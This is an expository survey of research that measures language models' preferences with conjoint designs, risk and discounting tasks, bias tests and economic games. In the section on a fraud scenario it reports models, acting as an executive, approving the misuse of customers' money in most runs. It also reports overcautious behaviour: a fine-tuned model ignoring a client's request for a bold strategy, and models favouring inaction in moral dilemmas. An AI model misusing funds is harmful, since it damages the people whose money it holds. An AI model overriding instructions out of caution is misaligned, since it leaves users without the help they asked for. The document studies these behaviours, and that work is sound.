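Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and gave AI agents a simple instruction to buy something suitable for a typical person. Each page showed eight real products in two rows of four. For each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, the researchers generated 500 pages with random positions, prices, ratings, review counts and tags. They used the logarithm of the price in their logit, because $15 means something different for toothpaste and for a washing machine. A feature with weight $\beta_k$ then offsets a price increase by a factor of $e^{-\beta_k/\beta_{\text{price}}}$, which gives these percentages:

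| Change to a listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" tag from the platform | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| "Sponsored" tag | −8% | −14% | −11% |

If a product moved from the bottom row to the top, its price could more than double and Claude Sonnet 4 would still be as likely to choose it. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce its effect, and position still mattered when they received a plain text list instead of a web page. The agents' purchases would also affect sellers who had no say in who uses the agents. In some categories, the agents never bought certain brands. Rewriting a product's description without inventing features raised its share of GPT-4.1's purchases by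 5.6 percentage points on average, and by 21.8 points for one mouse pad.

These agents are from 2025, and such estimates go out of date quickly. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top row.

The largest percentages are also less certain than they look. The random changes kept most prices within about a third of the original, so a doubling is an extrapolation. The weights also may not carry over to simpler choices, as another experiment by the same team suggests. It showed the agents eight listings that were identical except that one was 10% cheaper. Based on GPT-4.1's price weight, it should have picked the cheaper listing about 14% of the time, but it did so almost 99% of the time. Even a small price gap decides the choice when nothing else differs, whereas agents can easily overlook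 it or give other features more weight when real products differ in many ways.

This probably helps explain why Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo found much lower prices for position in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026). They offered models two closely matched products and raised the price of one until the model chose it only half the time. This measures the price of position directly, without fitting a logit model. First position was worth at most 3.2% to the models that responded strongly to price, but 14% to GPT-4o mini and more than 80% to Amazon's Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B, which hardly responded to price.

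The same experiment shows why it is hard to judge a seller's influence without varying prices. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose headphones marked "Only a few left in stock" 95% of the time, but it no longer favoured them once they cost 1.6% more. It chose headphones marked "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" only 72% of the time over a rival whose card said that 1 in 10 buyers returns it, yet it favoured them until they cost 22.3% more. Those two cards give the same information, so a customer could pay a fifth more because of a change in wording. Results also varied a lot between models. A recommendation from audio experts was worth a 19.8% higher price to GPT-4o but only 1.6% to Claude Sonnet, partly because Claude Sonnet was so sensitive to price.

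None of these experiments put a price on an ethical attribute. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) comes closest, but it uses single choices instead of a conjoint design. In one task, 76% of people chose to buy a fruit basket for $50 at a farmers' market rather than for $45 at a chain store. Claude 3 always chose the market, while five other models of its generation did so at most 5% of the time. One pair of prices shows only that the market was worth more than $5 to Claude 3 and less than $5 to the others. Offering the same baskets with gaps of $1 to $20 would show where each model switches. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) instead asks models directly how much people should pay to avoid environmental damage. The answers are stated preferences, so they may not predict what a model would choose when spending money, such as whether it would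 book the cheapest flight.

### Moral dilemmas without a price

Conjoint designs don't need a price. Goli and Singh, for example, used one to study how models trade money against delay. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment from the 2010s, people decided which group a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The groups varied in attributes such as age, sex, social status and size. The experiment collected 39.6 million choices from 2.3 million people, according to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026).

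The standard measure for such data is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which runs from −1 to 1. To calculate it for age, the researcher subtracts the probability of sparing the older group from the probability of sparing the younger group, and averages over all combinations of the other attributes. The worldwide figure for sparing the young was 0.49, so people spared the younger group in about 75% of cases and the older group in about 25%. Unlike a logit weight, the AMCE doesn't assume a formula for utility, but it depends on which other attributes the scenarios include. *MoCa* (2023) explains that it is unbiased only if earlier questions don't affect later answers and the order of presentation doesn't matter. With a language model, the researcher can start a new conversation for each question and randomise the order.

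*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) put the dilemmas to language models and compared their nine AMCEs with those of people. If $m_k$ is the model's AMCE for attribute $k$ and $h_k$ is the human one, the distance between them is

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9}(m_k-h_k)^2}$$

The analysis left out every reply that didn't clearly pick a side, so a model that refused most of the dilemmas would get a score based on the few it answered.

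*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) applied this measure to 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and about 1 trillion parameters, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Standard models were given 10,000 scenarios, and those that reason before answering were given 5,000. On average, a model with ten times as many parameters was 21% closer to people. Size explained half of the variation in distance on a logarithmic scale. Reasoning also brought models closer, especially small ones, while release date made no clear difference.

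Takemoto describes the trend as an improvement in moral judgement, but part of it may arise because small models answer more erratically or are more swayed by position. A model that answers at random has an AMCE of zero on every attribute, which puts it far from people. Erratic or position-biased answers would therefore put small models further from people even if they don't hold different values. Reporting each model's position bias and its consistency on repeated scenarios would help separate these explanations.

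A model whose choices are closer to people's isn't always better. The scenarios include differences in social status and physical fitness. If the players tended to spare people of high status, a model that ignored status would be further from the human average, but many people would consider it fairer. The nine separate effects are therefore more informative than the distance from that average, because a reader can see from them which groups a model favours.

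### Varying the pressure to commit fraud

The studies so far varied the options. Researchers can also keep the options fixed and vary the situation, which shows what makes a model more likely to do wrong. In *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues at the Bank of Italy did this with a story based on the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The model played the chief executive of a firm that holds customers' money. The head of trading asked to use that money to cover a loan, and the model could refuse, approve part of the sum or approve all of it. The researchers counted any approval as misconduct.

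They varied seven features of the situation: the executive's risk aversion, trust in the traders and outlook on the future, and the firm's market conditions, regulation, governance and debts. Each had a neutral version, a version that should encourage misconduct and a version that should discourage it, which gives $3^7 = 2{,}187$ combinations. They ran each combination 25 times, for 54,675 runs per model, and fitted a logistic regression:

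$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{7}\left(\beta_{i+}x_{i+} + \beta_{i-}x_{i-}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of misconduct, $x_{i+}$ is 1 when feature $i$ takes its encouraging version, and $x_{i-}$ is 1 when it takes its discouraging version. Each version has its own weight because a lenient regulator might have a larger effect than a strict one.

With every feature neutral, the misconduct rate was 10% for OpenAI's o1-preview, 41% for GPT-4 Turbo, 76% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and nearly 100% for GPT-4o. Risk aversion, expected profits and regulation generally shifted misconduct in the direction economic theory predicts, but by different amounts in different models. The seven features predicted Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions best (a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.63) and GPT-3.5 Turbo's worst (0.07). A regulator might hope to influence a model like Claude 3.5 Sonnet by changing the firm's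 incentives, but this would have much less effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which misused the money in 75% of neutral runs.

The same weight can have different practical effects in different models, so researchers need to convert weights back to probabilities before comparing them. A weight of −1 would cut misconduct from 41% to 20% in GPT-4 Turbo, but only from 99% to 97% in a model that almost always approved the loan.

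The newest model in the study, o3-mini, came out in January 2025, so the rates don't show how current systems behave, although researchers could rerun the same design on them. All 54,675 runs also use the same scenario about one firm, so they provide little evidence of how a model would handle, for example, a false insurance claim. The assigned role can also affect the results, because a model may approve the loan to portray a desperate executive convincingly.

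### When the model stands in for consumers

Market researchers also use language models as synthetic respondents, which answer conjoint surveys in place of customers. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) gives a model the profile of an American beer shopper, including age, income and recycling habits, and asks how many extra dollars that person would pay for a six-pack with various eco-labels.

In *Your Reviews Replicate You*, Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026) used individual Reddit users' posts to build a "digital twin" of each user, a language model that retrieves the user's relevant comments before choosing. The twins predicted the real users' preferences with 87.73% accuracy. As with GPT-5.4's predictions about life stories, some of that accuracy may come from general patterns in what most people prefer. Xuan and colleagues then had the twins choose between computer monitors and used the choices to estimate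 weights for features such as resolution and panel type. They considered these weights consistent with the real market.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Economic Modeling*, got worse results from unaided models. They used a conjoint survey about delivery options in which tens of thousands of customers had made millions of choices. Estimating the weights from a language model's choices gave a slightly larger error than using a small sample of real customers. The researchers then used 10% of the human data to train a correction that predicted a customer's choice from the model's choice and the features of the options, and the error fell substantially. The model's choices therefore contained useful information, but the researchers needed data from real customers to extract it.

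Customers differ more than the model's answers do. Suppose half of all customers always buy the certified headphones and half always buy the cheapest. A single set of weights would wrongly describe every customer as wavering between the two. A model's judgements about a person may also contradict one another. If a model estimates that a customer would pay $50 for one lamp and $30 for another, it should also estimate that she would pay $20 to swap the second for the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested judgements like these and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise them.

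Even perfect synthetic respondents would reveal little about a model's own values. A model can predict that a shopper will pay an extra 40 cents for an eco-label because its training data includes a lot about shoppers, but it might give the label no weight when it shops without instructions. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) separates a consumer's preferences from the choices of the agent that acts for them, because the agent may reflect those preferences imperfectly.

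## Measuring attitudes to risk and delay, and cognitive biases

An AI assistant that advises someone on where to put her savings has to judge how much risk she should take and how long she should wait. Economists measure attitudes to risk and delay with short lists of choices between sums of money. Psychologists study cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from a standard of good reasoning, by describing one problem in two ways and checking whether the answer changes. Researchers can easily give these tasks to a language model, but many of the tasks are so famous that its training data probably includes them, along with the usual answers.

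### The Holt-Laury list

The economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury published the best-known measure of risk aversion in 2002. It consists of ten choices between two lotteries. Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60, so little depends on luck, while option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both options, and rises from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Most people start with A and switch to B, and the later they switch, the more risk averse they are.

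Suppose a researcher gives a model each row 40 times, 20 in each order, in a new conversation each time. The last column shows hypothetical results.

| Row | Chance of higher prize | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B | Times the model chose A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 | 40 |
| 2 | 20% | $1.68 | $0.85 | 40 |
| 3 | 30% | $1.72 | $1.23 | 40 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | 40 |
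| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | 37 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | 28 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | 13 |
| 8 | 80% | $1.92 | $3.10 | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | $1.96 | $3.48 | 1 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 | 0 |

The model usually chose A in rows 1 to 6, which makes six safe choices, and switched to B in row 7. A chooser who cared only about the average payoff would switch in row 5, after four safe choices, so this model is risk averse. To express this as a number, economists usually assume the utility function

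$$U(x) = \frac{x^{1-r}}{1-r}$$

where $x$ is the payoff and $r$ is the degree of risk aversion. It is zero for a risk-neutral chooser and negative for one who seeks risk. (At $r=1$, the function becomes $\ln x$.) The two options in row 6 have equal expected utility when $r$ is about 0.41, and those in row 7 when it is about 0.68. Since the model prefers A in row 6 and B in row 7, its $r$ lies between these values. Four safe choices would give −0.15 to 0.15, five would give 0.15 to 0.41, and seven would give 0.68 to 0.97.

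These ranges look narrow, but they cover large differences in attitude to risk. A model with an $r$ of 0.41 would value a 50% chance of $100 at $31 for certain, while one with an $r$ of 0.68 would value it at $11.

Some models switch more than once. Suppose one usually picks A in rows 1 to 4, B in row 5, A in row 6 and B from then on. Its choice in row 5 implies an $r$ below 0.15, and its choice in row 6 implies one above 0.41, so no single value fits. The researcher should first draw more answers in those rows, because a nearly even split can easily tip the wrong way, and check whether the order of the options explains the reversal. If it persists, she can count five safe choices, but should report the whole range from the first switch to the last, −0.15 to 0.68. She can also fit $r$ to all the answers at once with the choice rule

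$$P(A) = \frac{EU_A^{1/\mu}}{EU_A^{1/\mu}+EU_B^{1/\mu}}$$

where $EU_A$ and $EU_B$ are the expected utilities and $\mu$ measures noise, much as the temperature does in the softmax rule. For the model in the table, the best fit is an $r$ of about 0.55. If a model often picks A in row 10, it is turning down a certain $3.85 for a certain $2.00, and the researcher should discard its estimate.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) adapts this kind of list to AI systems and presents each choice equally often in both orders. Some researchers instead show the whole list and ask where the subject would switch, which guarantees a single switching point but hides any inconsistency. The lotteries also vary. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compares models with people in four cities. Every choice in the Sydney list includes a guaranteed payoff, while both options in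 the Dhaka list are risky. A model that gives extra weight to certainty could therefore look cautious on the Sydney list but not on the Dhaka list.

### Alignment training can make a model more cautious

A developer may change a model's attitude to risk without meaning to. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) gave 50 models five risk tasks, 100 times each, though not the Holt-Laury list. The models differed widely in their attitudes to risk, and their ranking on the tasks involving money stayed fairly stable when the stakes rose 10-fold or 100-fold.

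The researchers then fine-tuned five models on 178 questions with harmless, helpful or honest answers, such as a refusal to explain how to build a bomb. The effect was largest for Mistral 7B, which had received little such training before.

| Task | Mistral before | Mistral after |
|---|---|---|
| Rate its willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Bet any part of $10 on a gamble | $5.65 | $1.05 |
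| Pick one of six gambles, from 1 (safest) to 6 (riskiest) | 4.05 | 2.00 |
| Put money in a share index rather than bonds, from 0 to 10 | 5.84 | 3.49 |

Across the five models, a 10% rise in the score on ethics questions went with a 2% to 8% fall in risk-taking. GPT-4o barely changed, probably because it already answered more than 90% of the ethics questions correctly. When told to be risk-loving, the fine-tuned Mistral still bet nothing, while the original bet $8.16. This would be a failure of direct alignment if a client had asked for a bold strategy. But a version trained only on the harmlessness examples bet $9.00 under the same instruction, so this kind of training doesn't always make a model ignore instructions about risk.

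It isn't clear that the ethical content caused the change. The comparison includes only five models, however often each one answers. Mistral's change is among the largest, but fine-tuning also lowered its score on a sentiment test from 70% to 17%. Training another copy on 178 neutral examples, such as recipes, would show how much of the effect comes from fine-tuning of any kind. In the wider sample, a model's place in a safety ranking explained only about 9% of the variation in its place in the risk ranking on two of the tasks.

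The betting task is also ambiguous. The prompt offers a 33% chance to "win two and a half times the amount you bet". If winners also keep their stake, each dollar bet gains 15.5 cents on average. If they don't, it loses 17.5 cents on average, so a risk-neutral model would bet nothing.

Ouyang and colleagues also had Mistral read transcripts of firms' calls with investors and predict changes in capital spending, on a scale from −1 (a large decrease) to 1 (a large increase). The average prediction fell from 0.124 before fine-tuning to 0.001 after it. An investor who relied on the fine-tuned model would hear about fewer planned expansions. The models in this study are old, so the effect could be larger or smaller in current ones.

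### Choosing between sooner and later

To measure patience, researchers offer a smaller reward soon or a larger one later. The usual discount function is

$$V = \frac{R}{(1+\delta)^{d/12}}$$

where $R$ is the reward, $d$ is the delay in months, $\delta$ is the yearly discount rate and $V$ is the value today. With a discount rate of 10%, $1,100 in a year is worth $1,000 now. A higher rate means less patience.

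In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a choice between 1,000 tokens (an invented currency) in one month and a larger sum 1 to 36 months after that. The larger sum included interest of 5% to 200% a year. They asked in 22 languages and shuffled the order of the options. For each combination of language, delay and interest rate, they collected 100 answers from GPT-3.5 and 10 from GPT-4.

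GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22% of the time, and offering more interest made almost no difference. Its choices seem to have depended on the dates, and on the amounts only when the dates were the same. No discount rate describes this pattern, although a fitting program might still return one.

GPT-4 responded to interest but was very impatient. When the question was in English and the rewards were in dollars, its estimated discount rate was 119% a year, compared with 4% to 30% in earlier studies of people. At 119%, $1,000 in a year is worth $457 today, while at 30% it is worth $769. With rewards in tokens, GPT-4 chose the later reward 16% of the time when it answered directly and 34.5% when it explained its reasoning first, so its discount rate depends on which way it is asked to answer.

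Both models are obsolete, so these rates describe past systems, not current ones. The prompt also told the model to assume it was a survey participant, and the researchers inserted a reply in which the model agreed to do so. GPT-4's answers could therefore be predictions of what a participant would say, rather than the advice it would give a saver by default.

People often become less patient when the sooner reward is immediate, which economists call present bias. A hyperbolic discount function, $V = R/(1+kd)$, allows for this. If $k$ is 0.2 per month, $1,000 today is better than $1,100 in a month, but $1,100 in 13 months is better than $1,000 in 12. Under the standard function, adding 12 months to both dates never reverses the choice. Goli and Singh placed the sooner reward a month away to avoid present bias. To measure it, a researcher should repeat the questions with an immediate reward.

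### Gains, losses and prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now. Their prospect theory describes this with the value function

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\alpha} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

where $x$ is the gain or loss. If $\alpha$ is below 1, each extra dollar matters less than the one before. If $\lambda$ is above 1, losses count for more than equal gains. In 1992 they estimated an $\alpha$ of 0.88 and a $\lambda$ of 2.25 for people. With these values, someone would accept a coin toss that could lose her $100 only if it could also win her at least $251. The theory also includes a weighting of probabilities, because people tend to overweight small ones.

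One of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments presents the same choice in two ways. In the first version, participants imagine receiving $1,000, then choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, they imagine receiving $2,000, then choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both versions offer a choice between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain $500 in the first version but gamble in the second.

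With an $\alpha$ of 0.88, the certain $500 has a value of 237 and the gamble 218, so the certain gain is better. For losses, both values are negative and are multiplied by $\lambda$, so the gamble is less bad.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models this problem and 15 other classic questions, and collected 100 answers to each question from each model. Six questions were about preferences and ten were about beliefs, such as judgements of probability. The researchers classified each answer as rational, human-like or neither. The table shows how many questions the largest model in each family answered mostly in each of these ways.

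| Model | Human-like on preferences (of 6) | Rational on beliefs (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Smaller and older models generally gave fewer human-like answers about preferences and fewer rational answers about beliefs. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human. But all the models are from 2024 or earlier, and six questions are few for a general claim about preferences. The classification is also too strict in places. A model that gambles in both versions of the $1,000 problem is consistent with expected utility theory if it likes risk, but the researchers count it as neither rational nor human-like.

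Correcting the biases was difficult. Telling the models to act as rational investors raised the share of rational answers by about 4 percentage points on questions about preferences and 3 points on questions about beliefs. Adding a summary of prospect theory, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it describes, lowered the share by about 29 points on the three questions related to the theory. Developers can't assume that warning a model about a bias will reduce it.

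### Is the model reciting a famous experiment?

Textbooks usually report what most people choose in preference problems, but give the correct answer to probability puzzles. A model that had memorised the textbooks would therefore produce much the same pattern as Bini and colleagues found. Training on published experiments can make a model appear to have a human bias, or hide a bias it does have. Binz and Schulz had the same worry about GPT-3.

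One test is to change the prizes in the Holt-Laury list. If the utility function above is right, multiplying every prize by seven shouldn't change the switching point. Changes that should move the switching point are more informative. For example, if option B's lower prize rises from $0.10 to $1.00, any $r$ between 0.41 and 0.68 predicts three safe choices instead of six. A model that still switches in row 7 is probably reciting the original experiment.

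A researcher can also disguise the problem with a new story. Suppose a school receives 40 laptops and can then have 20 more for certain or a 50% chance of 40 more. In the paired version, it receives 80 and must either give up 20 or accept a 50% chance of losing 40. This keeps the structure of Kahneman and Tversky's problem but few of its words. If a model shows the human pattern with dollars but not with laptops, it may have memorised the original. It might also have a good reason to be more careful with a school's property, so the researcher should change the numbers and the story separately to see which one affects the choices. If the pattern remains after both changes, recall is an unlikely explanation, though the model could still have learned the general habit from human writing.

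Bini and colleagues generated hundreds of random series and asked six models to forecast the next values. People tend to expect a high or low value to persist for longer than it does. The three smaller models made the same mistake. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to the best possible forecast one step ahead, but they made the human mistake when forecasting five steps ahead. No textbook contains these series, so the larger models' rational answers about beliefs don't all come from recall.

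Researchers can also generate new tests in bulk. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2025) used 30,000 newly generated tests to measure 30 biases in 20 models. Published tests can end up in the training data of later models, so it makes sense to keep some versions private.

### Framing and the bias towards doing nothing

The effect size for a pair of framings is the difference between the shares of answers that favour the same option under each framing. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* describes a test in which GPT-4 played 500 different clinicians. GPT-4 recommended lung cancer surgery in 75% of answers when the description gave survival figures and in 12% when it gave the equivalent mortality figures, a difference of 63 percentage points.

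Omission bias is a tendency to prefer inaction, or to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models had a stronger omission bias than people. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the experiments. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 Americans answered 13 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing. The models endorsed doing nothing more often than the people did. A second study, with 474 people, used reworded dilemmas and found that the models, unlike the people, also tended to answer "no" whether that meant acting or doing nothing.

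*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured omission bias with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend is waiting for an instruction to kill it, and the model has to say whether to give that instruction. In the second, the friend will kill the deer unless the model says to stop him. The answers should be "yes" and then "no" if the model favours ending the deer's suffering, or "no" and then "yes" if it favours letting the deer live. Answering "no" to both counts as omission bias, and "yes" to both counts as action bias.

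| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

The larger model in each family had less omission bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least, but the framing changed which outcome it favoured in 29% of pairs, compared with 16% for Llama 3.1 70B, so a developer who chose between the two on omission bias alone would pick the less consistent model.

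These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues selected scenarios on which moral theories disagreed. The average rate was about 30% on these scenarios and 17% on a random sample from the full set. Because inaction is always the "no" answer, the design also can't separate a preference for inaction from the habit of answering "no" that Cheung and colleagues found. Asking "Will you let your friend go ahead?" would make "yes" the answer for inaction. The labels also need checking, because Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral choices.

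### An error, a copied pattern or a preference

An alignment researcher who finds a bias has to decide what kind of problem it is. The difference in GPT-4's advice on lung surgery is an error, because the patient's chances are the same in both descriptions and no reasonable values would justify changing the advice. The researcher can confirm this by showing the model both descriptions together and asking whether they call for the same advice. If it answers yes, its separate answers contradict its own judgement, and she can train it to answer consistently without deciding how much risk a patient should accept.

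A bias that comes from human text should already be present after pre-training, though not necessarily at the same size as in humans. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* found that GPT-4o judged people's competence from their faces, seemingly more strongly than human participants did. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 and found strong omission bias in the chatbot, but not in the pre-trained model or in Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that chatbot training introduced the bias. The pre-trained model is weaker evidence than Centaur, though, because models without fine-tuning often answer nearly at random, which would show no bias.

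Some apparent biases may be preferences. Risk aversion isn't a mistake in itself, and many people believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it. Someone who holds this view could refuse both to order the deer's death and to prevent it without contradicting herself. To test whether a model has such a preference, a researcher can gradually raise the benefit of acting, for example from saving one animal to saving 50. A model that gives inaction a certain weight should eventually act, and the number at which it switches measures that weight. If it never switches, it may be following a rule against acting or just answering "no". The researcher can find out which by rewording the question so that "yes" means not acting.

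If a tendency turns out to be a preference, the developer has to decide whether the model should have it. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that developers should judge a bias partly by how well it works in practice. Reluctance to recommend action could protect a user who asks whether to leave his job after one bad week, but it could lead to a patient's death if the assistant tells nurses when to call a doctor.

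## Measuring concern for others with economic games

An AI assistant that negotiates a rent or divides a bonus among staff gives one person what it takes from another. Economists study such decisions with short games in which each player's choice changes what the others earn, whereas a choice between lotteries, or between money now and money later, can affect only the chooser. Choices in these games reveal a player's social preferences, meaning the weight it gives to other people's payoffs, fairness and reciprocity (returning kind or unkind treatment).

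### Five games and the motives they test

| Game | What happens | Main motive |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | One player divides a sum with a recipient who has no say | Generosity |
| Ultimatum | A proposer offers a split, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything | Responder: dislike of unfair treatment |
| Trust | An investor sends money to a banker, the experimenter triples it, and the banker decides how much to return | Investor: trust. Banker: reciprocity |
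| Prisoner's dilemma | Two players each cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns the defector more, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect | Cooperation with one partner |
| Public goods | Members of a group can pay into a pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares equally | Cooperation with a group |

The dictator game comes closest to isolating concern for others. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, a 2026 study of norms in two games, calls it a pure measure of prosociality because the recipient can't return a favour or retaliate. But a player might still give half only because an equal split is the social norm.

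The other games mix concern for others with other motives. A proposer in the ultimatum game may offer a fair split to avoid a refusal. In human experiments, most offers are between 40% and 50%, whereas dictators give away 20–30% on average, according to the tutorial *Fehr-Schmidt inequality aversion*. Fear of refusal probably explains much of the difference. An investor in the trust game may be generous, or may just like risk. If the same players meet repeatedly, they may also cooperate to earn more later. *Why social preferences matter* uses the word "reciprocity" only for responding to kind or hostile actions without expecting any future gain.

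### Putting numbers on envy and guilt

In 1999 the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a utility function for players who dislike unequal outcomes. With two players, it is

$$U_i = x_i - \alpha\max(x_j-x_i,\,0) - \beta\max(x_i-x_j,\,0)$$

Here $x_i$ is the player's own payoff and $x_j$ is the other player's. The parameter $\alpha$, which economists often call envy, measures how much the player dislikes each dollar by which they are behind. The parameter $\beta$, or guilt, measures how much they dislike each dollar by which they are ahead. In larger groups, the formula averages the gaps over all the other players. Fehr and Schmidt assume that $\beta$ is no larger than $\alpha$, because people usually mind being behind more than being ahead. They also assume that $\beta$ is at least 0 and below 1. If $\beta$ were 1, a player would be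 willing to throw away a dollar to reduce their lead.

Suppose a responder in the ultimatum game receives an offer of 2 out of 10. Accepting leaves the proposer with 8, so the responder is 6 behind and has a utility of $2-6\alpha$. Refusing leaves both players with nothing, so the responder's utility is 0. The responder therefore refuses if $\alpha$ exceeds 1/3.

A dictator who gives away $g$ out of 10, up to half, keeps $10-g$ and is ahead by $10-2g$. The utility is

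$$U = 10-g-\beta(10-2g) = 10(1-\beta)+(2\beta-1)g$$

If $\beta$ exceeds 1/2, each extra dollar given raises the dictator's utility until the split is even, and if $\beta$ is below 1/2, the dictator keeps everything. Giving more than half never helps, because the dictator would lose money and end up with less than the recipient. The formula therefore predicts gifts of nothing or exactly half, except at $\beta=1/2$, where any gift up to half is equally good. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that some dictators' choices require a nonlinear version.

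The standard dictator game therefore can't distinguish a $\beta$ of 0.4 from complete indifference to the recipient. Varying how much a model must give up for equality can separate the two. In each choice, the model can either take 10 and leave its partner nothing, or give both of them an equal payment, the size of which changes from one choice to the next. The table shows how four choices would bound both parameters for an imaginary model.

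| Choice | What the model does | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or refuse 2 out of 10 | Refuses | α is above 0.33 |
| Accept or refuse 3 out of 10 | Accepts | α is below 0.75 |
| 10 for itself and 0 for its partner, or 7 each | Takes the 10 | β is below 0.3 |
| 10 for itself and 0 for its partner, or 8 each | Takes 8 each | β is above 0.2 |

This model would give nothing in a standard dictator game, although it gives up 2 to raise its partner's payoff from 0 to 8. Its parameters would not be unusual in a person. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) cites typical human values of 0.6 to 1.0 for $\alpha$ and 0.2 to 0.3 for $\beta$. That study estimates models' $\beta$ from their average offers in the ultimatum game. This is risky because a model may make a generous offer only to avoid refusal, whereas in a dictator game the partner cannot refuse.

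Some players don't fit the formula. Someone who cares about the total payoff would choose 5 for themselves and 8 for their partner over 5 each, while an inequity-averse player would choose 5 each. Charness and Rabin gave people six two-option dictator choices with different payoffs, and *General Social Agents* (2025) repeats these choices with AI agents. The utility function in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* includes an inequality weight, which can be negative to represent a player who prefers unequal outcomes.

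### A sound protocol

Researchers should vary the payoffs while keeping the rules the same. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses several versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Two other versions raise the 5 to 6 or 7. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, a player who is certain that the partner will cooperate should also cooperate if $\beta$ exceeds 0.4 in the standard version, 0.5 when the payoff is 6, or 0.57 when it is 7. In the last version, one-sided defection also produces a higher total than mutual cooperation (7 against 6), so a player who cares about the total but not about equality would defect.

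Players are rarely certain what their partner will do, so the researcher also has to find out what the model expects. If a player's $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.6 in the canonical game and the partner cooperates with probability $p$, the expected utility is $3p-3(1-p)$ for cooperating and $2p+(1-p)$ for defecting. Cooperating is better only if $p$ is above 0.8. Two models with the same concern for others could therefore make different choices because one is more confident that the partner will cooperate.

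*Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) describes an experiment on people that included six short ultimatum games. In each game, the proposer chose between an equal split and one that favoured the proposer, ranging from 60–40 to 85–15. Participants made decisions for both roles without knowing which they would have, and reported what they thought others would do. Collecting decisions for both roles is also useful when testing AI models, because it distinguishes a model that offers half and accepts almost anything from one that offers half and rejects anything less.

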